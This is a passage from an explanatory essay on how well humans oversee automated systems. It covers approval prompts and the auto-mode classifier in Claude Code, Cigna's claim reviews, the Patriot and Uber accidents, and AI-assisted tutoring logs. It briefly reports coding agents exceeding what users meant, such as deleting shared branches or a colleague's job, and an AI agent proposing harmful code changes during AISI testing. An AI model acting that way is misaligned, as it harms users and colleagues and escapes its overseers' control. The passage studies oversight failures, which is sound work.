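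Users can't judge a command well just by reading it, because the danger is often that it does something they didn't ask for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Developers routinely run commands like these for legitimate reasons. The best reason to ask the user for approval is that they know better than anyone what they meant. But at every prompt, they have to work out what the command would affect and compare that with their request.

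The agent's description of a command can also mislead the person approving it. Anthropic built its automatic check to exclude the agent's own prose and the descriptions attached to its commands, so that the agent could not use them to get a bad decision. A human approver sees the description alongside the command and may read only the description.

Some dangers do not appear in the approval prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some "model files" before running the tests. The download command runs a second package that steals data, but it looks routine, so a developer could read the whole prompt and still approve it.

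### Rare dangers and high approval rates

If a share *p* of all requests is dangerous and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those, then a share *p*(1 − *d*) of all requests is both dangerous and approved.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, so *p* is 0.001, and two reviewers each approve every safe request. The first catches nine of the dangerous requests and approves the other 9,991 requests, while the second catches one and approves 9,999. Their approval rates, 99.91% and 99.99%, look almost the same, although the second reviewer lets through nine times as many dangerous requests.

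Real reviewers also refuse safe requests, perhaps because a command is clumsy or because they have changed their minds. A reviewer who approves 97% of the 10,000 requests refuses 300. At least 290 of those are safe, and the other ten may or may not be the dangerous ones. A reviewer with a 97% approval rate could therefore have caught every dangerous request or none of them.

If the reviewer refuses a share *f* of the safe requests, the approval rate is 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*. When *p* is 0.001, catching every harmful request rather than none lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all other variation in the rate comes from how often reviewers refuse safe requests.

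The same example helps explain approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine requests for approval. If each prompt takes ten seconds to read properly, reading all 10,000 takes nearly 28 hours, and the reviewer finds ten dangerous commands in that time. On average, about a thousand safe requests separate one dangerous command from the next. During each run of safe requests, a reviewer who approves everything unread gets the same results as a careful one and finishes sooner.

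When Anthropic introduced the automatic check, it described approval fatigue as a problem and said that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. A better way to measure *d* is to plant dangerous requests and count how many are refused.

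### A planted command for 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study that the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

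Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for only part of the failure, because roughly five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they saw it early. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures also describe different people, and Anthropic does not say how it chose when each tester would see it. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

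An organisation might use both checks in the hope that a person will catch what the classifier misses. Anthropic reports that the tester blocked six commands that the classifier allowed, and that the classifier blocked 800 that the tester approved.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

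Adding human review to the classifier raises the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16, but they caught six. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless, so both checks tend to miss them. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate of about 100 commands getting past both checks, when 110 did. The error is small here because the testers caught so few commands, but it grows as reviewers get better. Reviewers who caught half of all dangerous commands would add 58 to the classifier's total if their errors were independent, and far fewer if they mostly caught the same obvious cases as the classifier.

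The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, or might be in more of a hurry. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which should, if anything, have made them more careful than usual.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, the study also cannot show what produces the 13.6%. It could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could address the first problem by choosing reviewers well, but not the second. Planting two or three commands per tester would have helped to distinguish them.

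The planted commands were also recognisable as dangerous without knowledge of the project's purpose, which made the classifier's task easier. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. A user who remembers what they meant has an advantage in such cases, but this experiment gave testers little chance to use it.

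Anthropic sells the product that did well in its own study. Willison, who does not work for the company, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

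### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out single actions.

A developer can compare a plan with what they wanted more easily than they can a single command. The plan might propose to move the login code into a new file, update the tests and remove the old version. A command halfway through the work, such as one that deletes a folder, makes sense only to someone who remembers where it fits. A plan also comes once per task, before the developer has turned to other things, while commands arrive one after another and interrupt that other work. This contrast suggests that people review better when what they are reviewing is large enough to have a purpose they can recognise.

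The 39% has other possible explanations, though. Developers may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or want to improve a first draft, and most rejected plans were probably not dangerous. The figure shows that people engage with plans, but we don't know how often they would catch a harmful step, because nobody planted one to test this. A plan also may not specify exactly what the agent will do. A plan to "clean up old branches" could mean deleting three branches on one laptop or thirty on the company's server. A person who reviews only the plan still relies on some other check for the actions that follow.

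Users also change the unit of review themselves, usually by turning prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a common language such as Python, which in effect allows almost anything. 62% of users had turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

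The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users had left in place. An employer that requires human approval of every command may get far fewer approval prompts than its policy requires, because each developer can turn them off with a click. Administrators can forbid some of these settings, but developers then still face all the prompts that made them want to turn them off.

### The new default

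Based on this evidence, Anthropic made the classifier the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chooses otherwise. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The classifier now decides whether to allow actions that carry real risk. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. For most commands, the user has therefore moved from in the loop to on the loop.

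Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on) themselves, even though it has just found that people catch one dangerous command in seven. The recommendation makes sense if people read a few prompts they know to be serious better than they read hundreds of routine ones. The experiment did not test that, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and a filter automatically passes 9,000 safe ones. The reviewer then reads 1,000 prompts, of which one in a hundred is dangerous instead of one in a thousand. In practice, the filter will also pass some dangerous requests, and the reviewer will never see those.

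Some developers already divide their work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's customers use the classifier. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his own coding. Before it existed, he had begun to build a filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, verifies each step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples don't show how common these practices are.

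Kunsman's habit complicates another piece of the company's evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode leads to less harm. But if careful users switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious harm, regardless of how actions are approved. A fair comparison would need to assign similar tasks to the two modes at random.

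### Cigna's medical directors

Bulk approval predates AI agents. Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts as a reason for the test or treatment. Cigna automatically pays the claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor on its staff, who signs off on the denials.

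In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who added that 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

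One denied claim was for a $350 vitamin D test taken by Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The medical director who signed his denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. The test had confirmed that van Terheyden lacked vitamin D, but when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna had estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most wrong denials would never come to its attention.

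Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate. In a longer reply, it said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. It said the review happens after treatment, so it does not keep anyone from getting care, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said PxDx is simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence.

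The 94% is the share the software approves without a doctor, so it doesn't measure how carefully doctors handled the other 6%. Matching codes is much simpler than what a language model does, but a doctor who signs a batch of the software's denials is in the same position as a developer clicking through approval prompts.

Anthropic's testers could have read the dangerous command in front of them, but former Cigna employees told ProPublica that medical directors saw no patient records. A doctor who sees only the codes that the software has already compared can confirm that they do not match, but cannot discover that this patient needed the test. Giving that doctor ten minutes instead of one second would change little without the patient's file. As in the Lavender case, the main fault would lie in how the organisation set up the review.

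Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna's health plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025, holding that Cigna could not read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A doctor who pushes the button is in the loop, but on the judge's reading the plans required the doctor to make the decision.

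Drozd decided only whether the patients' claims were plausible, not whether their account was true. He let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, but dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also explains why three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that these three had no such letter. The patients alleged that Cigna often fails to disclose its use of the software, but they had no evidence to rebut the officer's statement, so people who want to contest a hasty review may first have to prove which kind of review they got.

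The two sides still disagree about what the doctors did. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients describe the doctors' reviews as superficial rubber-stamping. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its medical directors approved a denial only after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. Two named patients remained in the case when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026. The parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the two could represent a wider class, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut.

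### Arrests after a face match

Police who use face recognition are supposed to check its results before they act on them. The software compares a face from camera footage with a large collection of photographs and returns the most similar ones. American police departments commonly treat a match as a lead, which an officer must corroborate with other evidence before arresting anyone.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a poor image from the shop's security video to his old driving-licence photograph. The document reporting the match carried a warning that the match was not grounds for an arrest. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had seen the thief only in the same video. Police held Williams for about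 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

A person had nominally checked the match, but the software had searched a huge collection for the face most like the one in the video. Williams was therefore bound to resemble the thief, and a witness comparing his photograph with the video would tend to choose him. The line-up repeated the software's comparison, when the police needed evidence of another kind, such as a phone record that placed him near the shop. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. They had also followed a face match with a photo line-up, this time with the victim. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the department agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face match, or on a line-up that directly follows one without independent evidence.

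Human review sometimes stops a harmful action. In July 2026, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a human maintainer of an open-source project refused a harmful code change that an AI agent had proposed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, several of the agents' attempts came close to succeeding, and human vigilance, rather than a reliable technical barrier, stopped them.

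## Supervising a system that runs by itself

The maintainer who refused the AI agent's code change had time to think, because the change could not enter the project without approval. But a system that acts by default keeps running while its supervisor decides what to do. To stop a mistake, the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide to intervene and act in time, and the action then has to take effect.

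### How the chances multiply

Take the radiologist whose head-scan tool sends its reports straight to the emergency doctor. Suppose she notices something odd in 80% of the wrong reports and works out what is wrong in 90% of those. She decides to withdraw 90% of the reports whose fault she has understood, and she does so before the emergency doctor acts in 80% of those cases. The hospital's software delivers 95% of these timely withdrawals to the doctor's screen. Her chance of stopping a wrong report is then:

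0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.49

No single figure looks alarming, yet about half of the wrong reports do their damage. (Each percentage covers only the cases that got through the previous step, so the multiplication holds even if the steps affect one another.)

The product can never be larger than its smallest factor. If the radiologist's attention slips and she notices only 20% of the wrong reports, her overall chance falls to 12%. Perfecting everything else would raise it only to 20%, so giving her a more prominent "withdraw" button would help very little.

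Too little time can reduce the product to zero. If the emergency doctor starts treatment within two minutes of receiving a report, and the radiologist needs at least three minutes to compare the report with the scan, the radiologist can't act in time, however skilled she is. Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting all use up the same few minutes, so a delay in an early step leaves less time for the rest.

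### Attention when nothing happens

Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial control rooms, concluded from earlier experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Suppose a fault appears once a month. A supervisor who looks away for an hour will almost always find that nothing has happened. With every quiet hour, they become more confident that the system works but learn nothing about what a failure would look like. People who approve actions one by one face a similar problem, but they at least get a prompt when there is something to check, while a supervisor may have to spot a fault without any signal.

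In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed research on people who monitor automation and concluded that they are very poor at detecting its failures. They are even worse at it when the system rarely fails. Researchers have found complacency about automation in air traffic control and in simulated industrial plants, and investigators have found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

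People who only watch also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what a system is doing, why, and what will happen next. A driver who brakes knows why the car has slowed and already has their next move in mind. A passenger who grabs the wheel has to work all of this out first. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have to take over in an emergency don't have that time. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that the switch from monitoring to controlling also takes time.

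### The hardest interventions and the least practice

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. People develop both through regular practice, which they no longer get once the process is automated. The work is also harder than the routine control they used to do, because they take over only when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge warned that an experienced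 operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may have lost that skill, and that their corrections could make the process swing back and forth.

A more advanced system therefore depends more heavily on the person when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the safety profession. It argues that specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to control, although few of their solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

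Automation can still reduce accidents overall, even if it makes operators worse at handling faults. Suppose operators of a manual plant face 100 dangerous faults a year and handle 90 of them, which leaves ten accidents. Automation cuts the faults to ten, but the operators, now out of practice, handle only five, which leaves half as many accidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a similar effect in aviation, where automation has made flying much safer while giving pilots fewer chances to take control in complicated situations. Bainbridge's argument concerns how much of the remaining risk a supervisor can remove. A company that assumes its supervisors will still handle 90% of faults will overestimate the safety of the automated plant.

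### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at those that threaten the area it protects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), its descent matched the flight profile that Patriot's software used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent an identification query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they did.

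Patriot classified the object by default, but the crew launched the missile, so the crew supervised the classification and were a gate for the launch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2002 Army document that made automatic mode, which has no such gate, the default. They add that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This approval did not prevent the engagement because the person had accepted the classification.

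The crew noticed the object immediately. They failed to understand what it was, and the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found many reasons for this besides the crew's own judgement:

- The software's criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
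- Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two identification modes. The Tornado did not answer in the other mode, probably because of a power failure that its own crew could not see.
- Training had concentrated on recognising generic threats instead of identifying false alarms, and had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The board also found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute was too short to investigate thoroughly, but waiting might have supplied the missing evidence. If the object had been a missile, though, waiting could have killed the crew. The board found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, and it listed those rules among the contributory factors.

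Kahn and colleagues treat the Patriot incidents as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which the crew were biased only if they could have recognised contrary evidence with reasonable effort. It isn't clear that they could. The screen and the identification check agreed, and the best contrary evidence was in an air picture they did not have. Training them to be more sceptical would have helped only if it had made them wait or given them another source to check.

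The F/A-18 was shot down on 2 April. A military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reported that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

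The Board calculated that coalition sorties outnumbered real targets by more than 4,000 to one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft. Even that low error rate would be far too high for crews trained to trust the classification.

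The Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. But it found that a largely automatic protocol, which suits a heavy missile attack, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also criticised the identification system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the weak links between air-defence units. It called for more operator control.

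More control is not enough if people misread what the system shows them. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, a similar US Navy system whose training and doctrine favour human decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

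### The Tempe crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself along a mapped route. In the driver's seat was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

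| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
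| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians and operators said they encountered them routinely.

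Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If braking within the system's limits still couldn't prevent a collision after that second, the car would only slow down gradually, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

The operator could have stopped in time if she had been watching. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and respond. To stop short of Herzberg, the operator needed to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. Her last chance to do so came about two seconds before impact, and she looked up about a second after that.

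The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to stop before reaching her. Even an immediate alert would have left a person almost no time to react. The plan therefore depended on the operator noticing the danger before the system identified it.

Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

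Automation seems to have contributed to this operator's lapse, even though watching television at work was her choice. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance a few months earlier. She wasn't the only operator to lapse. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it checked the camera footage infrequently. An employer who needs hours of unbroken attention should expect some people's attention to lapse and should find out whose does.

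The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to do this. The company had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator took over recording unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

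Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, early enough to give a quick operator a chance to react. If the operator did nothing, automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

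The NTSB also listed Herzberg's impairment by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death* (2019).

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. The second operator may help less than the NTSB expected, because in Skitka's flight experiment a second person watching the same displays reduced neither kind of error. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay, and these changes don't depend on anyone's attention.

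### Experienced users of a coding agent

People who supervise AI agents usually face less danger than a missile crew, but they must go through the same steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, meaning that the agent did not ask before each action. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40% of sessions.

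Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that they interrupted around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it hands control back to the user.

On a favourable reading, experienced users supervise better because they stop wasting attention on routine approvals, watch the work as a whole and step in when it matters. The 80% increase in the rate of interruptions suggests that they aren't losing interest. The Decoder was more sceptical, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run to the end.

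The rise in interruptions could also come entirely from the shift to auto-approval. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones, and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. With 20% of sessions auto-approved, the overall rate is 5% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%). With 40%, it is 9% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21%). These rates match the study's figures, even though no user in the example has become a better supervisor. Anthropic could test this explanation by publishing separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session.

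Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to danger, such as changing their minds or remembering a detail. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from the average newcomer from the start.

The study also left unclear how much of the rise reflected trust. Anthropic noted that Claude Code then required manual approval by default, so part of the rise may reflect users setting the product up to suit themselves. Since August 2026, many new sessions have started in auto mode, so a repeat of the study could no longer assume that users who saw fewer prompts had chosen to.

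To tell better supervision from less supervision, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions users stop before they take effect. They could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in auto-approved sessions, as Anthropic did with permission prompts. They could then follow the same users from their first weeks to their hundredth session on comparable tasks. If experience improves supervision, users should catch a growing share of the planted actions and interrupt mostly around risky steps. If users are just watching less, that share should stay flat or fall while the agent gets more freedom. Records of when users had the agent's window in view would help show whether they missed an action or saw it and let it pass.

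Such users can do only what the system's speed allows. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a single turn can contain many commands. If a command deletes a folder in a tenth of a second, a user can stop it only by anticipating it. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. That is longer than the half hour for which Bainbridge thought people could watch an uneventful display, so a user is unlikely to watch the whole turn and may only read the result.

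### Three months of reading the logs

Reviewing a system's work afterwards removes the time pressure. In October 2026, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* described eight tutors who did this for three months in a university statistics course, where an AI learning assistant helped 159 students with weekly exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

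The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload manageable and felt free to do the job in their own way. They also called the job "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and mentioned it less in their weekly meetings as the term went on. One complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". These tutors had plenty to read, but much of it was the same, whereas live monitoring is dull because little happens.

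The tutors also couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before students saw changes based on them, so the comments changed the assistant only once. In week nine, the researchers used them to rewrite its instructions, telling it to explain less and give hints that revealed less of the answer. At the same time, they gave the tutors new tools, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. The tutors liked both, and most rated their sense of mastery higher afterwards, but in the final workshop all eight still raised doubts about their impact.

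Filtering conversations makes reviewing them more bearable, but it can also make the review less reliable. Tutors who pick the most interesting conversations no longer read a representative sample, and they could go months without noticing a fault that occurs only in short, dull exchanges.

The study covers eight tutors in one course and describes their work, but it didn't measure how many bad answers they missed. Its figures still allow a rough estimate of what periodic review can find. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. Eight tutors reading five conversations a week for twelve weeks would read 480, or about a fifth if each interaction was a separate conversation. Suppose they choose conversations at random and recognise a fault half the time they read one. Each occurrence of a fault then has about a 10% chance of being found. A fault that occurs once will probably be missed,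 but one that occurs ten times has a 65% chance of being found (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one that occurs 50 times is almost certain to be found.

After-the-fact review therefore suits faults that recur and do limited harm each time. It can also reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single case. It protects later users only if somebody changes the system. In the course, every student used the unchanged assistant until week nine.

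Whether supervision can help the person already affected depends on the harm. The new tools let tutors message a student whom the assistant has misled, so the student can correct the misunderstanding before the exam. A hospital may be able to recall a patient after a wrong scan report, if treatment hasn't already harmed them, but nobody can undo a missile strike on an aircraft.

Even with more time to review, people can still disagree about what counts as a fault. The tutors contradicted one another about how much help the assistant should give, and one noticed that they had criticised opposite behaviours in different chats. The tutors asked for a common standard. The researchers conclude that a better interface could show tutors where they disagree, but that the teaching team or the organisation responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave.

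## Working on the task together

A person at an approval gate can accept or refuse a proposal but has no part in making it. Co-working lets them change the work before there is a proposal to approve.

*Magentic-UI* (2025), by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, describes a Microsoft research prototype that offers both. In one example, an employee asks its agent to book a shuttle to work. The agent drafts a plan, and she corrects the booking link and the pick-up point. While the agent makes the booking, she takes over its web browser to choose another seat, then hands control back. The agent stops to get her payment details and approval. Afterwards, she can review its steps to check that it booked the right shuttle.

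The request for approval is the only gate. With that gate alone, she would have noticed the wrong pick-up point only at the very end, if at all. Other co-working designs collect separate answers from the person and the system, set them side by side and let each criticise the other's.

All these designs give people more influence over the result, but the evidence on whether they also help people catch the system's mistakes is less encouraging.

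### When to act, ask or wait

Taking turns requires a rule for whose turn it is. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Some researchers at the time wanted software that acted on the user's behalf, while others wanted better tools for users to operate themselves. Horvitz argued for combining the two, so that either the user or the software could take the next step.

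His twelve principles include allowing for doubt about what the user wants, choosing a good moment to interrupt, and making the software easy to start, stop and correct. When the software was unsure, he preferred that it do less but do it correctly. His test program, LookOut, read each email the user opened and looked for a meeting to schedule. If it found a date and time, it drafted an appointment for the user to edit. If it couldn't identify the time, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user.

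LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want this help, then weighed the costs and benefits of acting, asking and waiting. Suppose opening the calendar saves ten seconds if the user wants it and wastes five if they don't, and asking first costs two seconds either way. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the calendar, the average saving in seconds is:

- acting at once: 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*)
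- asking first: 10*p* − 2
- waiting: 0

With these numbers, the program should wait when *p* is below 20%, ask when *p* is between 20% and 60%, and act when *p* is above 60%.

The same reasoning explains why an AI agent should ask before running a dangerous command. If a wrong action wastes 500 seconds instead of five, acting without asking saves time on average only when the agent is more than 99.6% sure. But this assumes the user answers correctly. If they approve everything by reflex, each question takes two seconds and does not prevent any mistakes.

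### Five roles for the user

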